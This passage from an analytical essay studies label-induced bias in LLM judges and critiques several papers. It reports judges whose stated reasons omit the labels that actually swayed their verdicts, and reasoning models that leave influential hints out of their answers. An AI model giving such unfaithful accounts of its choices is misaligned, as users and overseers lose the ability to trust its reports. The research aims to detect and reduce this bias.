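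If the explanation is right, the label changed the question the model was answering from "Do you agree with this?" to something closer to "Is this what a person from China would think?" This is still a failure, because the model was supposed to assess the statement, but it is different from deciding that Chinese authors write worse arguments, and a clearer question might fix it. The examples come from a few extreme cases, and the average effects are much smaller than a fall from 85% to 0%.

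### Names of models

In an earlier experiment, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used the names of competing AI models as labels. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then picked the best post for each title with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The researchers report shifts of up to 50 percentage points in these choices, but no more than 12 points in separate ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

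The reported baselines are inconsistent. With no labels, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time according to one passage and 12.0% according to another. With true labels, it chose them 11.3% of the time. The paper's abstract describes a collapse in Gemini's opinion of its own work, which fits only the first baseline, since true labels barely changed the share relative to the second. The test also used only ten titles. Shares such as 1.34% can't come from ten votes, so the judges must have voted repeatedly on the same posts, which adds little information about other posts.

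Part of the result holds despite these problems. Across the three labeled conditions, each model's posts carried each name once, so differences in quality cancel when we average the choices by name. This calculation doesn't use the blind baseline. If names had no effect, each would average one-third of the choices, but the name "Gemini" averaged 13.0% when Claude was the judge and 16.5% when Gemini was. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labeled "Claude" and 18.5% of the time when they were labeled "Gemini".

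Saraf and colleagues conclude that judges assess a text more favorably when it is labeled "Claude" and less favorably when it is labeled "Gemini". The penalty for "Gemini" is fairly clear for these posts, but the experiment can't separate a judge's bias about itself from its bias about a well-known product, because "Claude" names both when Claude is the judge. The anonymous labels "your own selection" and "another language model" avoid this problem.

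### Which labels move judges, and how far

A judge's reaction to work labeled as its own isn't always favorable, and it depends on how the label presents the authorship. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher scores to work described as its own, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely chose posts that carried its name. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, all the models except o3-mini agreed less with statements when told they had written them. These studies differ in their models, tasks and wording, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

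Labels that identify the author as human or AI bias judges in a more consistent direction, mostly toward humans. In earlier work, Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges ranked the label "expert" above "human" and "human" above "LLM". This is consistent with the claim that judges in the summary experiment favored the label "LLM", because the alternative there was "traditional ML". A judge could consider an LLM a worse author than a person but a better one than an old program that copies sentences.

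The largest shifts came from names with specific associations, such as a shop that is supposed to be cheap or a country with a known position on Taiwan. The smallest came from the plain labels "a person" and "LLM" on statements that the models already agreed with. Part of this difference comes from what the studies measured. Song and colleagues compared nearly equal items against each other, and a label can change the result of such a comparison much more than it can change a rating already close to its maximum.

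Both the website experiment and the summary experiment included Llama-3.1-8B. When websites were swapped, its gap was 43.7 points for products, 11.8 for papers and 4.1 for hotels. The corresponding gap between the original and flipped labels on summaries is 62 points if the disputed counts track labels and 10 if they track candidates. Only the lower figure falls within the range from the website experiment, but that range is so wide, and a shop's name so different from "LLM", that the comparison only slightly supports the lower figure.

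## What the judge's explanation reveals

Experimenters can detect bias by checking whether the verdict changes with the labels, but to detect rationalization they need the judge's explanations for the pairs where the verdict changed. Some explanations may mention the label, as those from Germani and Spitale's models did with nationality, while others may cite only features of the texts.

### Labels that judges follow but rarely mention

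Marioriyad and colleagues measured verdicts and rationales together. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Six judges released in 2024 and 2025 compared each pair twice, with the labels swapped but the texts in the same order. In the recency test, for example, one text was labelled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950.

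The study reports each judge's verdict shift rate and its cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of rationales that refer to the label. On the factual questions, GPT-4o shifted towards the text labeled "2025" by 30 percentage points, Llama3-70B by 37 and Gemini-2.0-Flash by 13, and none of the three ever mentioned the date. Gemma-3-27B shifted by 37 points and mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales, while Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned it in 57%.

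The table gives the results for the creative-writing pairs. Shifts are in percentage points towards the labels "2025", "human" and "educated", and the columns marked "named" give the acknowledgment rate.

| Judge | 2025 or 1950: shift | Named | Human or LLM: shift | Named | Educated or uneducated: shift | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
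| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The dates' effect on Claude-3-Haiku is the clearest example of an influence that a judge didn't report. Its net shift of 71 points means it must have reversed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts when the labels were swapped, yet none of its rationales mentioned the date. For each of those pairs, it explained why one text was better and then why the other was.

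Even so, the two explanations may not contradict each other in detail. One story could have the better plot and the other the better prose, and the label might have determined which one the judge emphasized. Checking this would require comparing the qualities that the two rationales attribute to each story, and Marioriyad and colleagues report no such comparison.

Labels naming a human or an LLM as the author had little effect on the factual questions, where GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama shifted towards "human" by 6 or 7 points. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 6 is statistically significant at the 5% level only if no verdict moved the other way. On the creative-writing pairs, the same labels produced shifts of up to 45 points. The judges acknowledged these labels at most 2% of the time on either dataset, so a reader who relied on the rationales would have missed even the large effects.

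The paper's text defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that reverse when the labels are swapped, but its tables define it as a net difference, which is how often the judge picks the first text under one labelling minus how often it does so under the other. The published values must be net differences, because some are negative and a share of reversals can't be. They are therefore twice the label-meaning effect, so GPT-4o's effect is 15 points for the dates on factual questions.

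Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash in an earlier experiment, *The Silent Judge*, and published the percentages behind the differences they reported. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72 times in 100 when that answer was labeled "2025" and 42 times in 100 when it was labeled "1950". Given these percentages, the number of reversed verdicts could be anywhere from 30 to 86 in 100.

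None of the about 3,400 rationales in the published results of the 2025 experiment mentioned a label. But the later paper can't count as independent confirmation for GPT-4o. Eight of the nine GPT-4o shifts that appear in both papers are identical, which suggests that the researchers reused the results or repeated the test on the same pairs.

GPT-4o's acknowledgment rate of zero means it must have left out the date every time the date changed its verdict. A rate above zero is harder to interpret, because it covers all of a judge's rationales, including those for verdicts that the labels didn't change. Qwen's 57% is about 114 of its 200 rationales on the factual questions. If its verdict reversed on only 32 of the 100 pairs, the other 68 would account for 136 rationales, enough to contain all 114 mentions of the date. Qwen could therefore have mentioned the date only when it made no difference.

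### Omission and concealment

A judge may leave the label out of its explanation because it was told to explain something else. Marioriyad and colleagues told their judges to consider correctness and clarity and to give "a brief explanation of why this response is better." An answer such as "Its label says 2025" would explain why the judge chose the response, not why the response is better. A judge could therefore be swayed by the label, follow the instruction and never mention the label in its rationale, without hiding anything.

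Gemma and Qwen's explanations partly answer this objection. Both judges mentioned the date under the same prompt as the others, so the prompt doesn't rule out mentioning a label. But mentioning the date didn't lead them to correct for it, since they followed the dates about as strongly as GPT-4o and Llama did. The problem is therefore not only that judges leave labels out of their explanations.

But in these mentions, the judge may be citing the date as a merit of the response rather than admitting bias. One of the paper's examples of an acknowledgment is a rationale stating that the newer response "reflects more current information." That is a plausible merit in a factual answer, but much less so in a story. On the creative-writing pairs, Gemma's acknowledgment of the date fell from 46% to 0% and Qwen's from 57% to 5%, while their shifts fell only to 31 and 29 points.

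The education labels show the same pattern. Gemma mentioned them in 58% of its rationales on factual questions and 6.5% on creative writing. Qwen mentioned them in 76% and 13%, although its shift on creative writing reached 74 points. Judges may be more likely to cite a label when it can pass for a reason, but this is only a guess because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

A judge's explanation that leaves out the label's influence can mislead readers even if nothing in the model represents the label as a cause. Rationalization bias therefore doesn't require concealment, in which the judge would have identified the label as an influence and then left it out. The omission alone can't establish concealment.

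The experimenter could test this objection directly by asking the judge to list everything that affected its choice, including any information about the author. If the judge then named the label, the wording of the original prompt probably caused the omission. If the judge denied that the label had any influence while its verdicts continued to follow the label, its explanation would be false.

### Explanations for unchanged verdicts

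A label can also affect an explanation without changing the verdict. To look for this, Tapwal and colleagues select the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict blind and under flipped labels, then compare the two explanations. They convert each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings, written cos, is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Explanation drift is then:

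δ = (1 − cos)/2

Drift ranges from 0, for two identical explanations, to 1. Tapwal and colleagues report a drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 across the five judges and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

If these values are averages, they are implausible. Rearranging the formula gives cos = 1 − 2δ, so the average cosines would be between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries share a subject and much of their vocabulary, and the embeddings of such texts normally have a clearly positive cosine. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary or made its tone more confident, they reported drifts of 0.08 to 0.28, which correspond to much more plausible cosines of 0.84 to 0.44.

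The higher figures may be threshold rates, which Tapwal and colleagues define as the share of explanations with a drift above a cutoff τ. A rate of 0.75 would mean that three-quarters of the explanations drifted by more than τ, but the paper gives no value for τ. If it were very low, changing a few words could be enough to exceed it. The figures might even be cosines reported by mistake, in which case the drift would be only about 0.1 and the explanations would have changed very little.

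Any measure of drift needs a control for harmless changes to the prompt. At temperature 0, a judge that receives the same prompt twice should write the same explanation. But adding any text to the prompt can change the most likely word at some point, and every later word depends on that one. The explanation's wording may therefore change even if the added text has nothing to do with quality or authorship.

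To measure this effect, the experimenter should make a change to the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as rephrasing an instruction, and see how much drift it causes. Running the blind prompt again wouldn't work, since the prompt would be unchanged. If flipped labels produced an average drift of 0.14 and a rephrased instruction produced 0.12, most of the drift under flipped labels would have nothing to do with the labels. Tapwal and colleagues report no such control.

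They also measure label-aligned rhetoric, which is whether an explanation resembles a description of the favored label more than a description of the other label. An explanation scores 1 if its embedding is closer to the favored label's description, 0 if it is closer to the other's, and 0.5 if the two are equally close. The average score was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and no more than about 0.10 for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr.

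No judge's average reached 0.5, and Mistral's average of 0.43 means that more of its explanations were closer to the description of the other label. Tapwal and colleagues nevertheless interpret the scores for Mistral and Llama as the strongest label alignment. The low scores don't show that the judges resisted the labels, because explanations of summaries might resemble one of the descriptions more closely even in the blind condition. Scoring the blind explanations the same way would provide a baseline, but the paper includes no such scores.

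For Mistral and Llama, the placebo badges produced about the same scores as the authorship labels. Tapwal and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations shift towards even a placebo label. It could equally mean that the score reflects how these two judges usually write, regardless of the label.

A single embedding for the whole explanation also tends to blur which summary has which quality. "Summary 1 is complete but Summary 2 is vague" and "Summary 2 is complete but Summary 1 is vague" have opposite meanings, but they contain the same words and would probably have similar embeddings. A better measure would record which summary is described as more complete, more accurate or more fluent in each explanation, then check whether those descriptions switch summaries when the label is moved to the other summary.

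### How people explain their choices

Psychologists had already found that people don't always mention what influenced their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

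Another of their experiments more closely resembles a judge that follows a label and then praises a text's completeness. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He acted warmly in the version half of them saw and coldly in the other, but his appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these three traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students in the cold group said the traits had lowered their opinion of him, but it was their opinion of him that had lowered their ratings of the traits.

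People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Qwen often mentioned ethnicity, though ethnicity hardly affected its verdicts. This would be a similar error if Qwen presented ethnicity as a reason for those verdicts.

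Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the usual interpretation confuses a mental process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might accurately describe comparing the fabrics without knowing that a pair's position had affected the comparison. A judge's rationale could likewise describe real features of a text but omit the label that made those features seem decisive.

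In the stocking experiment, the bias is visible only across the whole group, because any one shopper might have had another reason for choosing the rightmost pair. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect individual false explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

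Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including later reports, the figure was no more than 26%. Their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features couldn't have been the reason for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

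Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, defines an unjustifiable factor as one that a person wants to take into account but knows they shouldn't. Friendship would be such a factor for a manager who wants to hire a friend and then finds merits in the friend's application.

The stocking experiment is the closest parallel to the label experiments. In both, something irrelevant affects a choice, and the explanations don't mention it. The parallel is incomplete because the shoppers also denied the influence when asked, and Marioriyad and colleagues didn't ask their judges about it. Applying Hsee's account would require evidence that a judge wants to use the label and knows it shouldn't, which neither verdicts nor rationales can provide.

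The label experiments also don't demonstrate choice blindness, since the judges explained verdicts they had given. But an experimenter could test for it, because these prompts put the verdict before the reason. After the judge writes "1", the experimenter changes it to "2" and lets the judge continue. If the judge defends the second text as fluently as it would have defended the first, the explanation depends more on the written verdict than on whatever produced the original choice.

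### Reasoning written before the answer

A model can instead write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought), but the reasoning may still omit an important influence on the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the evidence for this to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

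Later research tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. The acknowledgment rate covers only these cases, so it avoids the ambiguity in Qwen's 57%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

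How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. A second method counted certain key phrases as acknowledgments and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the main classifier gave a rate of 53.9%, while the second method gave 97.3%. According to the main classifier, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit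 hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Marioriyad and colleagues don't describe how they identified mentions of a label, so their intermediate rates are less certain than their zeros.

Young also searched for hint-related words in the reasoning a model writes before its answer and in the answer it shows the user. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

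Young suggests that the models recognize the influence of the hints and systematically suppress it in their answers. The gap shows that the models often processed the hint explicitly and then left it out. But the prompt asked them to select one option, so a short answer might omit the hint along with most of the other reasoning. The same objection applies to judges whose prompts ask only about quality.

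Hints in multiple-choice questions also differ from labels on texts. A hint names an answer, while a label such as "human" only identifies an author and leaves the judge to draw a conclusion. We therefore can't use Young's rates to predict how often a judge would acknowledge a label. The method can still be used on judges that reason before giving a verdict. If a judge discussed the label in its reasoning but not in its rationale, we could rule out that it had overlooked the label. If it mentioned the label in neither but its verdicts still followed the label, we could detect the bias no better by reading the reasoning than by reading the rationale.

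## When a label counts as evidence

A judge that follows a label isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the basic prompt of their experiment, Tapwal and colleagues put a label beside each summary and asked the judge which summary was "better overall." They write that all their prompts forbid external knowledge, but the published wording has no such rule, no warning that a label may be false, and no instruction to ignore the labels. A person given the same request might reasonably assume that the labels were there to help.

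Outside the experiment, these labels do predict quality. When the same five judges compared LLM summaries with those of older extractive programs, they almost always preferred the LLM's. Tapwal and colleagues don't say whether the judges saw labels in those comparisons, so labels may have widened the margin. Still, LLMs probably do usually write better summaries than programs that copy sentences.

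### The label as prior odds

Bayes' rule shows how much weight this knowledge deserves. Suppose one summary has the label "LLM" and the other "traditional ML", and set ties aside for now. The odds that the summary labeled "LLM" is better are:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The judge gets the prior odds from the label, before reading either summary, and the likelihood ratio from the texts. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable these texts would be if the summary labeled "LLM" were better than if the other summary were.

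If the LLM summary is better in nine out of ten such pairs, the prior odds are 9:1. When the texts favor neither summary, the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 9:1, and the probability that the LLM summary is better is 0.90. When the texts favor the other summary by 20 to 1, the odds become 9:20 and the probability falls to 9/29, or about 0.31. The judge should then choose the summary labeled "traditional ML".

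A verdict doesn't show how confident the judge was. If the label alone makes a judge 90% confident that the summary marked "LLM" is better, and the judge always picks the more probable winner, it will pick that summary in every evenly matched pair. It will also pick it in every pair where the texts favor the other summary by less than 9 to 1. A judge with only moderate confidence in the label could therefore pick "LLM" 1,000 times out of 1,000, just as a judge that ignored the texts would.

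### Testing the defence against the findings

If judges treat labels as evidence, labels should matter most when the texts are close in quality. Swapping the labels on an evenly matched pair moves the probability that candidate 1 is better from 0.90 to 0.10. If the texts favor candidate 1 by 99 to 1, the same swap moves the probability only from 0.999 to 0.92, so the verdict stays the same. The large shifts in the summary experiment did come from closely matched pairs. The behavior of the search agents that Song and colleagues tested is harder to defend this way. They often chose an item from a preferred website although it met one fewer of the user's requirements. Only a very strong prior could outweigh a failure that the agent could see.

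Swapping the labels should also reverse the effect. It did for website names and for the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", but it is unclear whether it did in the summary experiment, because the counts are disputed.

Neither pattern shows that a judge is reasoning well, though. A judge biased toward the word "LLM" itself would also be swayed mainly in close comparisons, and its preference would switch when the label was moved to the other text.

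Placebo badges should have no effect, but they shifted the judgments of several summary judges about as much as the authorship labels did. A judge cannot distinguish a meaningless badge that looks credible from a real one, but this justifies the shift only if one badge looked more credible than the other.

Identical texts should tie, because no prior about the labels can make one copy better than the other. The judges returned ties in nearly all of these comparisons. This result is more informative than the others because a judge biased toward LLMs could have chosen the copy labeled "LLM" without picking a worse text.

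The defence is weaker for pairs that are nearly equal. Human annotators called most of the same-model pairs they checked ties, so "equally good" has to be one of the hypotheses. Suppose that, based on the labels alone, the probability is 0.81 that the summary labeled "LLM" is better, 0.09 that the other is better and 0.10 that they are equal. The odds between the two summaries are still 9 to 1. Now suppose the judge reads them and finds the texts 20 times as probable if the summaries are equal as if either one is better. The probabilities become about 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69, and the judge should declare a tie.

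The judges in the basic protocol never called a tie between two different texts, with or without labels. If they followed the labels, they used them to decide comparisons that a careful reader would have called ties.

### What the text already shows

LLM summaries usually beat extractive ones because they are more fluent and cover more of the document. A judge that reads both summaries can assess these qualities directly. If it credits a summary for completeness and then adds the full 9:1 advantage because LLM summaries tend to be complete, it counts completeness twice.

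Employers face a similar problem when they know an applicant's test score and also the average performance of the applicant's group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a model by the economist Edmund Phelps in which the employer sees a noisy signal θ of the applicant's true skill q. The group's average skill is μ, skill varies within the group with variance σ², and the signal's error has variance s². If skill and error both follow normal distributions, the employer's best estimate is:

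E(q | θ) = [σ² / (σ² + s²)] θ + [s² / (σ² + s²)] μ

The estimate is a weighted average of the individual signal and the group average. As the signal becomes more precise, s² shrinks and the group average gets less weight.

The same formula works for summaries. Suppose LLM summaries have an average quality of 8 out of 10 and traditional ones 5, with a variance of 1 in each group. Two summaries, one with each label, strike the judge as a 7. If the judge's reading has an error variance of 1, it should estimate 7.5 for the one labeled "LLM" and 6 for the other. With an error variance of 0.1, the estimates are about 7.1 and 6.8. A judge that reads without error should give both a 7, regardless of the labels.

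A label should count only for what the judge can't check well. A judge that compares two summaries without the source document can't determine which one invented a figure, so an author's reputation for inventing figures is relevant. Tapwal and colleagues gave their judges the source document, so the judges could check both accuracy and coverage.

The judge could also use the document to check the labels, because freshly worded prose doesn't fit the label "traditional ML" if the judge takes that to mean extraction. Suppose the judge concludes that the labels have only a 20% chance of being right and would otherwise consider the two summaries equally likely to be better. Before the judge compares their quality, the probability that the summary labeled "LLM" is better is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.58, which is a weak reason to prefer it.

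Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may read poorly, and Phelps's formula gives more weight to the group average when the signal is noisy. This would excuse some of their reliance on labels. It also implies that judges that distinguish texts badly should rely on labels more than other judges do. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provides weak evidence against this. Two of its ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their blind ratings on every dimension. Excluding them raised the average label effect from 0.43 to 0.47 points, so they seem to have relied on labels less than the others. However, judges that bunch their scores this tightly have little room to show any effect.

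### Labels that say little about quality

The labels "your own selection" and "another language model" are harder to defend as evidence. The prompt contained every story element in a selection, so the selection could not misrepresent a source the judge hadn't seen. Neither label named a model whose reputation could count as evidence.

In blind scoring, two judges rated their own selections lower than other models' selections, so the label "your own" was evidence of lower quality by their own scoring. Grok 4.3 gave its own selections an average of 3.68 and other models' selections 4.35. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave its own 3.75 and the others 4.65. Yet both gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest label effect of all ten judges.

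If judges were using the label as evidence of quality, those that rate their own work highest when blind should raise their scores most under the "own" label. Across the ten judges, the correlation between the published blind gaps and label effects is about −0.14. With so few judges, this can't be distinguished from zero, but it does not support the evidential account.

The judges had no access to their own blind scores. A model released in 2026 might assume that it is better than the typical language model, since that group includes many older and weaker systems, and all ten could be right about that. But this belief should count for very little once a judge can see the story elements themselves. It would also be a poor guide in self-refinement, where a model revises its own drafts, because the model still has to find the faults in a draft even when the label "your own" is true.

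### Statistical and taste-based discrimination

The economists Fang and Moro define statistical discrimination as using observable characteristics, such as group membership, as a proxy for relevant ones that the decision-maker can't observe. It requires no hostility to anyone. In taste-based discrimination, a concept that goes back to Gary Becker's work, the employer dislikes a group and will accept a cost to avoid its members, however productive they are.

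A judge with a taste for LLM authorship would prefer the label "LLM" even when it knew that both texts were equally good. The summary judges' ties on identical texts are evidence against such a taste. A taste is a more likely explanation for the effect of the "your own" label, because judges rewarded that label even though it gave them so little evidence of quality. But a judge could also sincerely overestimate its own work. *Race Discrimination* (Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer, 2020) discusses models of "invalid statistical discrimination," a term that fits a judge that uses a label as evidence but is wrong about what the label predicts.

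To test whether a judge uses a label as evidence or simply prefers texts with that label, an experimenter could tell it that a coin flip decided which text got which label. The judge should then stop following the label if it had been using it as evidence. If it doesn't stop, it may simply prefer the label, but it may also have misunderstood or disbelieved the statement, so the experimenter would need to check for that.

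Phelps's employer pays every worker exactly what the available information suggests the worker will produce. Fang and Moro note that the unequal treatment in his model therefore isn't "economic discrimination", which means paying workers differently when their expected productivity is the same. But two applicants with identical test scores still receive different wages because of their groups. That difference is discrimination under the sociological definition quoted in Conversable Economist's *How economists and sociologists see racial discrimination differently* (2020), which covers differential treatment by race, with or without prejudice or intent.

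Label experiments measure differential treatment in this sense, so their results stand whether the judge was prejudiced, mistaken or making a sensible bet.

Guessing from a label can be sensible and still be useless as a measurement of quality. Suppose LLM summaries are better in 90% of pairs, and a judge follows the label in all of them. It is right 90% of the time, which many evaluators would accept. But in the other 10%, the traditional summary is better and still loses. If developers improved an extractive program until its summaries were as good as the LLM's, the judge would still record no wins for it, so the evaluation would miss the improvement it was supposed to measure.

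### Reputation counted twice

Anyone who uses a verdict to learn about two texts needs the likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence from the texts alone. A judge that takes the label into account reports the posterior odds, which also include the label's reputation. Suppose the texts are evenly matched, and so provide no evidence either way, but the judge reports odds of 9:1 because one is labeled as an LLM summary. A reader who already gives LLM summaries 9:1 odds of being better, and who takes the verdict as evidence from the texts, will multiply the two and get 81:1, or almost 99% confidence.

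In a ranking, the double counting can build on itself. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but A happened to win 60% of the last round of comparisons. The judge sees the models' names and takes that record as prior odds of 3:2 for A. In the next round, the texts clearly favor A in a quarter of comparisons and B in another quarter. In the remaining half, the texts are too close to outweigh the prior, so A wins those too, for a total of 75%. The judge now has prior odds of 3:1, which will outweigh the texts in even more comparisons, so A's lead grows although neither model has changed.

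Kenneth Arrow's theory of discrimination contains a related loop. Groups of workers start out identical, but employers expect one group to have fewer skilled workers. Members of that group then have less to gain from acquiring skills, so fewer of them do, which makes the employers' belief true. Fang and Moro call such beliefs "self-fulfilling stereotypes". Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer argue that economists overlook how disparities and discrimination reinforce each other. The loop in a ranking is simpler than Arrow's, because the verdicts influenced by a reputation are also the record that supports it.

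Arrow's theory also requires that employers have to pay to find out how productive a worker is, since otherwise they would not need a proxy. That condition may hold for a judge that would have to search for sources to check a claim, but it hardly holds for one that has both summaries and the document in its prompt.

### What the task permits

Whether a judge may use a label depends on the task it was given. A teacher marking an exam may know that one student usually gets the best grade, and that knowledge does help predict who understands the subject. The teacher must still ignore it, because the mark is supposed to record what the student wrote in this exam. A judge prompt can set the same rule by telling the judge to disregard the assistants' names, as some published prompts do. A judge that uses a name anyway has broken that rule, even if the name is accurate and the verdict is right.

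The basic summary prompt sets no such rule. "Better overall" most naturally refers to the texts, but a judge could treat a label as evidence of a text's quality without misreading the question. If the judges did follow the "LLM" label, it is fairer to say that they reasoned badly than that they disobeyed the prompt. They had the document, the summaries were nearly equal, and the wording gave them grounds to doubt one of the labels.

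Some uses of a label are errors regardless of the judge's instructions. A serial number with no connection to quality shouldn't change a verdict, and a good reputation shouldn't offset a defect that the judge can plainly see. The label "your own" also shouldn't affect the verdict when the judge has everything it needs to assess the work directly.

A judge can also use a label legitimately. If a user asks an agent to find a cheap product and a listing has no price, the shop's name may be the best available clue, provided the shop is usually cheap. An editor who asks which of two unsourced reports is more likely to be accurate would probably want the judge to consider who wrote them. In both cases, the label is informative, the missing fact is hard to check, and the user wants the best guess rather than a measurement of the text alone.

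Even when a label is good evidence of quality, it can justify only the judge's verdict. If the judge relied on the label but says it chose a summary for its completeness, its explanation is false.

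## Ways to reduce label-driven verdicts

Anyone who wants a verdict based only on the texts can start by hiding the labels from the judge. This doesn't require knowing whether the judge favors humans, LLMs or itself.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed authorship labels from debates between copies of one model. Each copy answers a question, reads another copy's answer and then answers again. The prompt normally labels the earlier answers as the model's own or a peer's. With these labels, when copies of Qwen-32B disagreed on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the probability of switching to the peer's answer exceeded the probability of keeping their own by 0.608. Without the labels, the difference was 0.024. Both answers came from the same model, so a copy that ignored authorship should show a difference near zero.

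The models in these debates were biased towards peers, whereas the judges of story elements gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Hiding the labels works in both cases, but a correction that always marked down a model's "own" work would have increased the bias in the debates.

### When hiding the label is not enough

Some systems need to see sources. A shopping agent, for example, may have to consider the seller, who determines delivery and returns policy. Telling the agent to ignore the source is less reliable than hiding it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that source preferences sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple prompts often failed to correct them. A designer could instead have the agent first compare products without seeing the sellers, then look up the sellers only for questions that depend on them.

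A judge may also recognize an author from the writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether small wording changes can prevent this. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's, without labels. The study focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, judges were more likely to favor an answer they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

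Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. On these cases, the share of correct verdicts rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small-24B and by 3 to 4 points for Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air. Human annotators compared original and altered answers 2,500 times and found no difference in quality. Judges also reacted more strongly to the synonyms when the altered answer was their own than when it was another model's, which supports the idea that the synonyms disguised the author. However, when Mahbub and Feng included the cases where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three.

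A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers had the judge's style, made the judge favor its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with. Hiding the author can't fix that, because a judge that rates a wrong answer as correct will prefer it whoever wrote it.

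It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from hiding the author. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. Only Llama-4-Scout favored its own, by 6.5 points. In a coding test by Mahbub and Feng, restyling the code raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 22.7% to 54.5%, but the model recognized its own code about as often (13.6% and 14.3%). Something other than recognition may therefore have changed these verdicts, though the percentages suggest the test had only about 22 cases.

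Rewriting also changes the texts under evaluation, so it's a poor choice when wording is one of the criteria.

### Judging under both labellings and both orders

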